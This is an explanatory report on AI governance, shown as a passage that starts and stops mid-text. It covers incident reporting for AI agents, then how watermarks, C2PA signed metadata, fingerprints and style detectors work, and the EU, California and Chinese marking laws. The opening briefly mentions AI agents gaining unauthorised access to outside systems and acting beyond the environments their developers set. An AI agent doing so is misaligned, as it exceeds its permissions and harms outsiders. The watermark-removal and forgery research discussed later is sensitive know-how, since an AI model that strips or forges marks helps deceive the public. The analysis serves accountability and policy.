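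METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain the model without parts of that data to see what changes. This could show why a model misbehaved, which an account of a single week cannot do. It would also be expensive and give outsiders access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets, so it makes more sense for a few serious cases than for every incident.

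Arnold and Llerena focus on what governments do with the information. They would give agencies the power to investigate after a report arrives, since officials often won't know what to ask until something has gone wrong. They would also let governments warn other companies that have the same vulnerabilities. Some US state laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments, even with federal officials who are better able to judge a national security risk. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries' regulators under suitable agreements, so American officials might learn about an American company's incident from the Commission.

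OpenAI promised in September to publish a disclosure framework within weeks. The Next Web argued that the most important question was whether the framework would set a threshold for disclosing misbehaviour that causes no damage. If each company sets its own threshold, regulators and the public will find it hard to compare companies.

Any new reporting trigger needs careful wording. A duty to report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organisations, whether or not the model had been released. It might miss the wiki incident, because the site accepts community edits and the agents may not have needed to break in. A duty to report whenever an agent acts outside the environment its developer set would cover all three cases, but also many trivial ones. Lawmakers could limit that duty to cases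 where agents affect outsiders or keep going after the developer has tried to stop them.

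## How watermarks and signed metadata work, and where they fail

Test results and incident reports go mostly to officials, while marks on generated content are for anyone who comes across it. Suppose that after the attack on the hospital, a fake picture of the building on fire spreads online. A journalist could look for a signed record attached to the file or a watermark hidden in the pixels, or ask the providers of image generators to search their logs. If the fake were a written statement from the hospital's director, the watermark would be in the choice of words.

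All these techniques depend on a step the provider takes when generating the content. Detection based on style works without the provider's cooperation, but its results are weaker evidence.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Camera makers and photo-editing software use it too. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out how software stores and signs a file's history so that later tampering shows. For a generated picture, the process runs roughly as follows:

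1. The image generator writes statements about the file, such as which tool made it.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes completely if even one byte of the picture changes.
3. It combines the statements and the hash into one record and signs the record with a private key that only the provider holds.
4. It stores the signed record, known as a manifest, inside the file.
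5. The journalist's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature against the provider's public key and looks up whether the provider is on a list of trusted signers.

An editing program can add its own manifest when someone exports a new version. C2PA recommends doing this only at significant events, because signing takes time and a long chain of manifests is harder to check.

If everything matches, the journalist knows that the signer made these statements about exactly this file, but not whether the statements are true. A camera can put a valid signature on a photograph of a staged scene.

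Signed metadata is very hard to forge without the private key, but easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its record. A screenshot is a new file that never had a manifest. Social media platforms have often removed manifests from uploaded pictures. Even if the manifest survives, compressing the picture again changes its bytes, so the hash no longer matches.

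One fix is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online registry and put a watermark in the picture that links to it. The explainer site imgkey describes this arrangement, known as durable Content Credentials. The journalist could then recover the manifest from a screenshot. But the link would be only as reliable as the watermark, and the registry would have to stay online for as long as anyone might want to check the picture.

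A missing manifest says almost nothing about a picture, because most pictures never had one.

### Watermarks in images, audio and video

A watermark survives a screenshot more easily than signed metadata does because it is part of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses. After the generator finishes a picture, a neural network called an encoder changes the pixels slightly. A second network, the decoder, later scores how likely a picture is to contain the mark. Developers usually train such networks together, so that the encoder learns changes people can't see and the decoder learns to find them after ordinary edits.

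The mark can also carry a short message, such as one identifying the generator that made the picture. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. Audio watermarks similarly alter a sound wave by amounts too small for listeners to notice.

Some research systems, such as Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, build the mark into the random noise from which an image generator starts. Users can't skip the marking because it isn't a separate step, but these systems work only with certain kinds of generator. Google chose an encoder because it can mark the output of any model.

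The decoder's score becomes a yes or no only when someone sets a threshold, and any threshold produces some false alarms. In their tests, Gowal and colleagues chose one that flags 0.1% of unmarked images. How much a flag means then depends on how common marked images are among those that people check:

| Images checked | Carrying the mark | Correct flags, if the detector misses none | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
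|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

A journalist checking one suspicious picture is probably closer to the first row. A platform scanning every photo for a rare mark would be closer to the second and would need a much stricter threshold.

A positive result shows that a tool using this watermark probably generated or edited the picture. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a negative result doesn't prove that a person made the picture, since one of the many other generators may have produced it.

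### The green-list watermark for text

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a watermark has to influence which words the model picks. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published the best-known method. Strictly, it works on tokens, but words are easier to follow. For each new word:

1. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score means a higher probability.
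2. The software combines a secret key with the previous word and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator sorts the vocabulary at random into a "green" share g and a "red" remainder. A different previous word produces a different sorting.
4. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green word, and the model picks its next word as usual.

In the main experiment the bonus was 2, which multiplies the odds of a green word by e², or about 7.4. If a green word and a red word each had a 50% chance, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time. A reader sees nothing odd, because either word would have fit.

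The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the green list for each position and counts how many words are green. Someone who writes without the key will hit green words at about the rate g, just by chance. For a text of T words with G green ones, the detector computes

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The top of the fraction is the number of green words above the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. So z is the surplus measured in standard deviations.

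Suppose half the vocabulary is green, so g = 0.5, and a 200-word text contains 130 green words. A text without a watermark would contain about 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.07. The surplus of 30 gives a z of 4.24, and about one in 100,000 texts without a watermark would score that high.

A 40-word text with 26 green words has the same 65% share. Chance would produce 20, with a standard deviation of 3.16, so z is only 1.90. About 3 in 100 unmarked texts would score that high, which makes the score too weak to justify accusing a student of cheating. If a teacher checked 1,000 honest answers of this length and flagged every z of 1.90 or more, about 30 would be flagged.

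The true number would be nearer 40, because the formula uses an approximation that is inaccurate for short texts. An exact calculation for 26 green words out of 40 gives about 4 in 100. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that the z-test produces more false positives than it should.

For a fixed share of green words, z grows with the square root of the length, so doubling z takes four times as many words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text only if z is above 4, a threshold that about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed. A text with 65% green words needs to be about 178 words long to exceed it.

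The stronger the watermark's signal, the fewer words are needed to detect it. In one of the paper's examples, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so chance would produce about 9 green tokens in a 36-token text. The text had 28, which is overwhelming evidence from a couple of sentences. In the paper's main experiment, the detector identified 98.4% of about 500 watermarked passages, each 200 tokens long and generated with an open model from Meta. Most of the passages it missed were predictable text.

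### Why predictable text carries little signal

Once a model has written "Barack", the next word is almost certainly "Obama". Suppose "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% and is red, while every alternative is green. The bonus for green words lowers that probability only to 99.3%, so the model still writes "Obama", and the word doesn't help the detector tell whether the text is watermarked. A much larger bonus would leave a signal, but only by making the model write the wrong name.

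Much computer code leaves little choice of wording. After the start of a standard loop, the rules of the language determine the rest, so a programmer and a model would type the same characters. Anthropic says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that code generally carries less of its watermark than other text, and that the mark can attach to arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. Facts and quotations also leave little choice. If a model recites a famous poem word for word, no detector can tell its copy from anyone else's.

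Proofreading leaves little signal for a similar reason. If a person writes 500 words and the model corrects eight of them, only those eight can carry the watermark. If the model translates the 500 words, it chooses every word of the translation, which therefore carries a full watermark even though all the ideas are the person's. A detected text watermark is evidence that the model was involved, but it can't show whose ideas the text contains.

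### How SynthID-Text differs

Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, has no green list and gives no words a bonus. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain how it picks each word by a knockout tournament:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to get a random seed.
2. The seed gives every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
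3. The software draws a set of candidate words from the model's own probabilities. Likely words can appear many times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the word with the higher score for that round advances, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. The winner of the last round becomes the next word.

The researchers mostly used 30 rounds. A real tournament of that length would start with more than a billion candidates, so the software can calculate the outcome instead of drawing them all.

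A single round shows how this leaves a signal without favouring any word overall. Suppose a sentence could continue equally well with "grey" or "overcast", and the software draws two candidates. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so it wins 75% of the time. After different preceding words, the scores may be reversed, which favours "overcast". Averaged over all the possible scores, each word still comes up half the time. But the winning words score 0.625 on average, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text, and the detector looks for that difference.

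Changing the source of randomness this way preserves quality better than a bonus does. When Google compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark, the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the model's probabilities somewhat.

The gentler setting is much harder to detect. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested Google's public version on two open models. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unmarked text, the detector found 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. It did little better than chance on code, where 25% to 31% of samples were identical with and without the watermark.

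Kirchenbauer and colleagues had detected 98.4% at 200 tokens with a far stricter threshold. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the older test used a distorting watermark on an older model whose next word was less predictable. Nemecek and colleagues also used the simplest scoring method, and Google's trained detector may do better. But part of the gap may well remain. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger models and in models trained on human feedback. If so, text watermarks will get weaker as models improve.

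Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude and hasn't disclosed its settings, so outsiders can't say how those detection rates apply to it. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested whether someone without the key could detect the watermark by asking Claude models thousands of times to choose a fruit after long strings of digits. A watermark keyed to the preceding tokens should push the choice in a consistent direction for each string.

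Claude Fable 5.1 showed such a pattern, and two models that had no watermark at the time did not. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and its refusals were spread unevenly across the strings, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. After Anthropic later added watermarks to the other two models, Sonnet 5 showed a pattern much like Fable's, while Haiku 4.5 still showed none. The Sonnet result is good evidence that the test was detecting the watermark, but only Anthropic's own detector could confirm it. Anthropic currently offers that detector to selected groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers.

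Privacy is even harder to check. Anthropic says its watermark carries nothing that identifies a user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could identify customers without adding anything to the text, by giving each customer a different key and checking which key matches. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it was doing this, so users have to trust Anthropic until an auditor examines how it manages its keys.

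### Provider logs and fingerprints

A provider can also recognise its own output without marking it, by storing a copy or a fingerprint of everything its system generates. When the journalist submits the picture of the burning hospital, the provider computes the same kind of fingerprint from it and searches its records for a match.

Two copies of a picture have the same hash only if every byte is identical, but their fingerprints stay similar even if someone resizes or compresses one of them. This tolerance means that unrelated pictures can match by chance. imgkey puts the false-positive rate of common systems at around one in a million, and notes that false matches become more likely as the registry grows. If that rate applies to each comparison, a search through 10 million stored pictures would return about ten unrelated ones, which a person would have to check.

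A good match in the provider's log can prove more than a watermark does. It can show when the provider's system made the picture and, if the provider kept the details, which account asked for it and what the request was. But a match on a short, generic text, such as a polite refusal of an invitation, proves nothing about any one user, because thousands will have received the same text. The log may also contain text the model didn't write, for example if a user pasted in somebody else's article and asked the model to repeat it.

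Dathathri and colleagues object that this approach requires providers to store every interaction, which raises privacy concerns, and to coordinate with each other. A journalist who doesn't know which generator made the picture would have to ask every provider. Keeping only fingerprints would protect users better, but the provider could no longer show what the original looked like.

### Detectors that guess from style

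Most tools called "AI detectors" are classifiers that have learned from examples how human and machine content usually differ. They don't look for watermarks or signed metadata. In text, they may pick up unusually predictable wording or phrases that models use often. Their great advantage is that they don't need the provider's cooperation, so they can be tried on any content.

The false-positive rate of style classifiers depends on who wrote the text. Dathathri and colleagues note that these classifiers may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and that they do poorly on kinds of text they weren't trained on. OpenAI withdrew its style classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy. With a watermark, a random key determines which words count toward detection, so a writer's style should make little difference.

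Picture detectors have a similar weakness. The head of ZeroGPT, which makes one, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause his tool to flag real images. He added that news photographs from war zones often have several of these qualities.

Generated content will become harder to detect by its style as it becomes more like human work. Watermarks don't depend on a difference in style, although watermarking text requires the model to have some choice between words.

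| Technique | What a positive result shows | What a negative result may mean | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The signer made these statements about this exact file | The file never had a record, or lost it | Ordinary copying can remove it |
| Image, audio or video watermark | A tool with this mark probably made or edited the content | Another tool made it, or the mark was lost | False alarms when marked content is rare |
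| Text watermark | A model with this key probably chose many of the words | The text is short, predictable, rewritten or from another model | Needs a fairly long and varied text |
| Provider log or fingerprint | The provider's system produced a close match | Another provider made it, or the log is gone | Privacy, and no search across providers |
| Style detector | The content resembles known machine output | The content resembles human work | Error rate varies with the author and subject |

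### Whether a watermark can resist a determined attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that under certain assumptions no watermark can be "strong". By a strong watermark they mean one that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without noticeably harming the quality of the output. The result covers text and images, and it holds even if the attacker doesn't know the key or the method. It rests on two assumptions about the attacker:

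- The attacker can judge quality, meaning that she can tell whether a changed version answers the original request as well as the first one did.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough such changes could lead from one good output to almost any other.

According to the theorem, an attacker with both abilities can almost always obtain an output that is at least as good and that the detector doesn't flag. This is because a useful detector must rarely flag unmarked work, so marked outputs can make up only a small fraction of all the good ones. Anyone able to find the rest can use them.

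The proof no longer applies if either assumption fails. An attacker who can't judge quality might erase the mark from a medical report and introduce a dangerous error without noticing. This gives specialist content some protection, but less each year as models get better at judging it. If small changes can't lead from one good output to many others, an attacker might be unable to reach an unmarked version. When there is only one right answer, as with a sum, the attacker can't change the output without making it wrong, but the provider can't watermark it either.

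If one of its assumptions failed, this theorem would no longer rule out a secure watermark, but another attack might still succeed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three text watermarks and two image watermarks, and removed all five with only minor loss of quality. The average z-score for the green-list method fell from 6.2 to 1.6, well below the usual detection threshold of 4. In November 2023, removing the watermarks still took some effort and expertise.

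The theorem guarantees output of equal quality, but the content may differ. That would satisfy a student who wants any good essay, but perhaps not someone who wants to hide the origin of a particular picture and needs the result to look the same.

The usual reply is that a watermark can be useful without stopping determined attackers, and Zhang and colleagues accept this. They say weaker watermarks could help keep generated text out of training data, or make cheating and misinformation harder. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) builds a compliance scheme on that basis. A provider would get a certificate before release, its detector would issue signed reports, and the detector would be recalibrated once the system was in use. The provider could make a limited claim that an auditor could test, for instance that its detector finds 90% of 500-word texts after light editing,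 and would not have to claim that the watermark survives everything.

A case from July 2026 supports the reply. A picture that seemed to show US Senator Mitch McConnell in great distress in a hospital bed went viral on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, showing it was fake, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The mark had survived screenshots on several platforms. Like many people who make fakes, whoever made the picture probably didn't know about the mark or didn't bother to remove it.

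The reply is convincing as long as people treat a mark as evidence that a picture is AI-generated, but don't treat a missing mark as evidence that it is real. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 fakes come from careless people who leave the marks in place, and 50 come from professionals who remove them. Detectors could catch almost all of the 950. But if the public came to believe that a picture without a mark must be real, the other 50, which are probably the most harmful, would become more convincing.

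### What robustness and forgery tests have found

The best image watermarks survive ordinary editing, which is a much easier test than a deliberate attack. Gowal and colleagues added marks to 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common edits, such as compression, added noise and changes of colour. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of unmarked images, Google's detector found 99.98% of the marked ones, while seven rival systems found between 66% and 91%. With every edit at its harshest setting, Google's system found 99.7% and the best rival 83%. Google chose the edits and tested its own product, so the results may exaggerate its lead over rivals.

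*Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) tested how well eight image watermarks survive editing by AI, which can redraw much of a picture. The test used five AI editors and a false-positive rate of about 1%. Detection of Tree-Ring fell to between 63% and 80%, depending on the editor, while the other seven systems stayed between 98.6% and 100%. When the researchers added ordinary distortions after the AI edit, three more systems fell behind the best four.

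Watermarks can also be forged. Someone could discredit a real photograph, such as evidence of a crime, by adding a false AI mark. *PP-Mark* (2026) reports forgery tests on Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, using thresholds at which the detectors flagged 1% of unmarked images. The detectors accepted about 95% of the forged Tree-Ring marks and all of the forged Gaussian Shading marks. These are research systems, and the result doesn't show that SynthID is equally easy to forge. But Gowal and colleagues themselves say that perfect security is impossible, and that they aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

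A watermark can be hard to remove by accident and still easy to forge, so a court or newspaper can learn little from its detection rate alone about how far to rely on it. Signed metadata is much harder to forge, because a forger would need the signer's private key. If a file carries both and they disagree, the signature is better evidence of what the signer stated, though neither rules out a mistake.

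Fact-checkers need access to detectors, but if detectors are public, attackers could also use them to check whether an attack had worked. Rijo reports that Google's public SynthID Detector bars bulk queries. This should slow such testing.

Several problems in 2026 came from the tools around the watermark, and possibly not from the mark itself. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot about an image of a person crying that the White House had posted on X. It first reported signs that someone had altered the image with Google's AI tools, but in a third test it said the image had not been made with them. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini gave contradictory answers about the same video file and appeared to mix up results within one chat. A chatbot adds a source of error because it may misreport a correct detector result. For anything important, a dedicated detector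 that shows its score would be safer.

Dedicated tools can cause confusion too. In October Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. A phone or an editing app may have used AI on some of the pictures without the politicians realising. The label would then be accurate but misleading, because it covers both invented scenes and real photos with improved lighting.

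### Open-weight models

Everything so far assumes that the provider runs the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, people can run it on their own computers, and the developer has no log to search. Most watermarks also come from software that runs alongside the model, such as Google's image encoder or the green-list step before each word. Users who run the model themselves can leave that software out, so their output has no watermark to remove.

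Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on open models is difficult. Developers can train the watermark into the weights so that the model produces marked output by itself, and researchers have done this for text and images. This would mark the output of people who use the model unmodified, which may be most users. But users can also change the weights, and no developer can guarantee that the watermark will survive further training. Older open models without a watermark will also stay in circulation.

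This limits what the journalist can learn from a clean result for the picture of the burning hospital. The forger may have used an unmarked model on a laptop, leaving no signature, watermark or log to find. The journalist could then use only a style detector, and its guess would be weak evidence.

She might do better to look for proof of what really happened. If a press photographer's camera had signed a picture of the undamaged building that evening, the signature would tie the picture to that camera, and a trusted time record could show when it was taken. That would refute the fake however it was made. Newsrooms would have to buy cameras that sign their pictures and to preserve the signatures through editing, but people who make fakes wouldn't need to cooperate.

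## Marking laws and their results in practice

The EU, California and China all now require companies to mark the images their generators produce, regardless of the model's size. A journalist checking a fake picture of a burning hospital therefore has a better chance of finding a mark than a year ago. How much better depends on how many providers comply and whether social media platforms keep the marks.

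### Who must mark what under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act puts duties on providers and on deployers, the people and companies that use a generator professionally. If an advertising agency makes a picture with OpenAI's image generator, OpenAI is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

The provider must put a machine-readable mark in the generator's output. The deployer must disclose only two kinds of generated content to the audience: deep fakes, which are images, sound or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools.

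The agency would have to label its picture if it showed a real hospital on fire, but a picture of a dragon would need only the hidden mark. *Article 50*, the official text from the European Commission, lets deployers of evidently artistic or satirical works disclose a deep fake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

The rule on text has a large exception. A publisher doesn't have to label an article if someone has reviewed its substance and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check doesn't count as review. Most newspapers will probably qualify. A dishonest site could also qualify by claiming that an editor read everything, and outsiders would find that claim hard to disprove.

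The Act also doesn't cover personal use. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes deep fakes privately and spreads them on social media. That person has no duty to label them, unless the activity regularly earns money or is otherwise professional. If someone made the hospital picture for personal use, the provider's hidden mark would be the only disclosure that Article 50 required.

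Providers must make their marking "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". They may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. On a plain reading, the feasibility limit applies to the quality of the mark, not to the duty to mark. So a provider can argue that no watermark would survive a determined attacker, but it can't use that argument to leave out the mark.

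Under the Commission's guidelines, source code, short strings of characters and data that passes only between machines need no mark. The guidelines also exempt material used inside closed industrial or product development work, such as film production, unless it is the final output. The exemption for code makes sense because code leaves few choices that a text watermark can use.

The Act exempts standard editing and tools that don't substantially alter the user's input. It will be hard to decide which changes to photographs qualify. Brightening a picture of a hospital is standard editing and adding flames is not, but a phone that sharpens a blurred face by inventing detail falls in between.

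National authorities will enforce most of the marking rules. The AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or when the generator is part of a very large platform or search engine. It would therefore supervise ChatGPT, while a start-up that builds on OpenAI's model would answer to a national authority. Enforcement will probably be uneven, because 27 countries each need staff who understand watermarking.

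### The extra time for existing systems

Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union had amended the Act to give providers four more months, until December, to mark the output of systems launched before 2 August. Newer systems had to mark their output from the start, and deployers got no extra time to label deep fakes.

That period has ended, and providers of the older systems have had to comply since 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000.

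Images generated before August do not need a label, though the Commission encourages deployers to add one. Billions of unmarked images will therefore stay in circulation, and detectors will find no mark in them.

### The EU's marking code

The European Commission published a voluntary code on 10 June 2026 to show companies how to comply. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026). This marking code is separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

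By the European Commission's count, 95 organisations have signed the section for providers and 192 the section for deployers. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image company Black Forest Labs. Meta signed too, although it refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more questions from the authorities.

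*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that no single marking technique is good enough yet. Signatories therefore mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both signed metadata and a watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. The code doesn't name a standard for the metadata, but IPTC, the news industry's standards body, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the criteria.

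The Commission's guidelines are looser than the code. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), they list watermarks, metadata, logging and fingerprints as possible techniques and let the provider choose. A company that hasn't signed the code could therefore try to comply with one mark. A signatory could too, if it proved that its single technique performed at least as well as the two the code usually requires. Logging or fingerprinting alone isn't sufficient under the code.

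Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only if it is at least 200 tokens long, or about 150 English words. A fake statement from the hospital's director could be shorter than that. The drafters say watermarks have "at least a basic level of reliability" at 200 tokens. That seems generous, given that Nemecek and colleagues failed to detect most marked prose of that length with Google's public version. Writers have also worried about quality, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in August experts rejected the claim that watermarks make AI writing worse.

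Signatories must also offer a detector free of charge. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users, but never journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or the authorities. Results must show whether they come from metadata, a watermark or something else, and users can download a signed copy. A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can still detect the old marks.

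Signatories may limit access to the plain-text detector to verified experts because its results are less reliable and could mislead people. The journalist would have access, while a teacher might have to apply through her school. This is a reasonable precaution against false accusations, but it leaves ordinary readers with no way to check a text.

A separate detector for every generator causes a statistical problem as well as extra work. Suppose the journalist runs a real photograph through 50 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags the photograph is

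1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%

The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can route queries through a common interface, build a shared detector, add a "signpost" (a publicly readable mark that points to the right detector), or choose another solution that works about as well. A signpost would let the journalist run one test instead of 50. It may be easier to remove because anyone can read it, but the main watermark would remain.

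The code is weakest on quality. Marks must survive compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning, and signatories must test them against deliberate attacks. But the code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own, so two signatories could both report "low error rates" and mean very different things. Red-team results have the same problem because companies score them in their own ways.

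The code's rules are also looser for open models. Signatories' terms of use must ban deliberate removal of metadata, but the documentation for open-source systems need only describe leaving the metadata in place as good practice. The code encourages but does not require model developers to build the watermark into the model itself.

The main rule for deployers is to show a visible label with the capital letters "AI", either an EU icon or an equivalent. The label must be on the content or look as if it is, and it must be noticeable without clicking. An audio-only deep fake normally starts with a short spoken notice.

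### California's law and its sudden revision

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the original law required providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and provide a free public detection tool.

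That version lasted less than two months. On 30 September California enacted SB 1000, which applied immediately and removed the million-user threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The law now covers any generative system that is publicly accessible in California, however few users it has. An analysis for the California State Assembly listed this among "various minor adjustments", which understates how much the change widens the law.

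SB 1000 also dropped the optional visible label. The *California AI Transparency Act* required the label to be clear and very hard to remove, but let users decide whether to include it. Dropping it loses little, because someone who wanted to deceive people would have declined the label.

The law still requires the hidden mark and specifies its contents in more detail than Article 50 does. The mark must give the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. It must now also state whether the system created the content or altered it. Cropping, resizing and colour changes don't count as alterations. The distinction would help in cases like the politicians' photographs that Google's detector flagged.

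California's law does not cover text, so the fake statement from the hospital's director would not need a mark there, whatever its length. In the EU, it would need one if it was long enough. More generally, according to the findings in SB 1000, "AI provenance technology is still developing" (quoted in TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*).

The law also covers companies that license a generator and then remove the marking. A provider that knows of such a case has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, which then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee doesn't report having done either, the provider must report the case to the state attorney general. Providers don't have to look for such cases, and because these duties apply only once they know of one, they have some reason not to find out, as with the incident rules.

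An earlier amendment, AB 853, places duties on other companies. Under the California Legislature's text, large online platforms must detect provenance data in what people upload from 1 January 2027. From the same date, sites that host generative systems may not knowingly offer systems that don't mark their output, according to a summary of the bill by CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom. Makers of cameras and phones have duties from 2028. The rule for hosting sites may matter most for small models, because thousands of developers distribute their models through a handful of sites.

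### China's labels

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, rely much more on labels that people can see. Services must add a visible or audible label where their output could confuse the public, for example with cloned voices, swapped faces or realistic scenes. A mandatory technical standard sets the details. On an image, the characters must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side, so a 1,500 by 1,000 pixel picture needs characters at least 50 pixels high. A video must show its label for at least two seconds at the start. An audio file can use the Morse code rhythm for "AI" instead of words.

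Services must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, containing the provider's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A screenshot would therefore remove the hidden label, though not the visible one.

Platforms must check the metadata of what users post. If the hospital picture still has its hidden label, the platform must tell viewers that it is AI-generated. If the label is gone but the user says they used AI, the platform marks the picture as possibly generated. If the user doesn't say so but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the picture as suspected. Neither the EU nor California has a warning for doubtful cases. Such a warning is useful if the platform's detector is good, but a detector that guesses from style could cast suspicion on an innocent photographer's work.

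In China, users can ask a service for a copy without the visible label. The service may agree if it explains the user's own duty to label the content, and it must keep a record of the request for at least six months. A forger could get a picture without the visible label this way, but the service would have a record of the request. These records also put anonymous satirists at risk, because Chinese services generally have to verify users' identities and the authorities can demand records.

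The measures set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws. They also ban removing, forging or hiding labels, and supplying tools to do so.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of generative systems of any size | Providers of publicly accessible systems of any size | Services open to the public |
| Content covered | Images, audio, video, text | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video, text, virtual scenes |
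| Hidden mark | Required | Required | Required, in metadata |
| Visible label | Professional users must label deep fakes and some public-interest text | None since September 2026 | Required where the public could be confused |
| Free detector | Signatories of the marking code must offer one | Required | Not required |
| Platforms | Encouraged by the code to preserve metadata | Must detect provenance data from 2027 | Must check uploads and show labels |
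| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Set by other laws |

### Should marking apply to every generator?

The proposals of 2023 mostly tied marking to the most advanced models, and there are still arguments for this. A few large services probably make most of the AI images that people see, and they can afford to build a good watermark, run a detector and test both. If the duty also covers a five-person start-up, the start-up has to spend money on compliance instead of its product, and it may still end up with a poor watermark whose false alarms make everyone's detectors less credible.

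Marking laws are also hard to enforce because users can strip the mark from an open model and an anonymous developer may ignore the law. A universal rule might then burden honest small firms without affecting the people who make harmful fakes.

The main argument on the other side is that even a weak model can produce a harmful fake. Training compute is a particularly bad guide to that harm. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, reported about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. If each chip sustained 10^14 operations per second, the total was

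150,000 × 3,600 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^22

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is nearly 200 times this amount. A marking duty limited to models above that threshold would have exempted an image generator while covering large language models that can't produce images.

Forgers can also switch tools. If only the ten largest generators add marks, a forger who learns this can use a smaller one. Requiring every generator to add them removes the easy alternatives, such as free websites and phone apps, but doesn't stop someone who runs an old open model at home.

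A threshold based on users, as California had until September, is a better compromise than one based on capability because it tracks how many images a generator makes. But people can still easily avoid marks by using small websites. There is a stronger case for requiring a basic mark on all generated content and making only the expensive duties depend on size. Small providers can use someone else's watermark and detector, which both the marking code and SB 1000 allow. The cost for a start-up then depends mainly on whether its supplier offers these tools at a fair price, which the EU encourages but does not require.

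### How many generators and platforms comply

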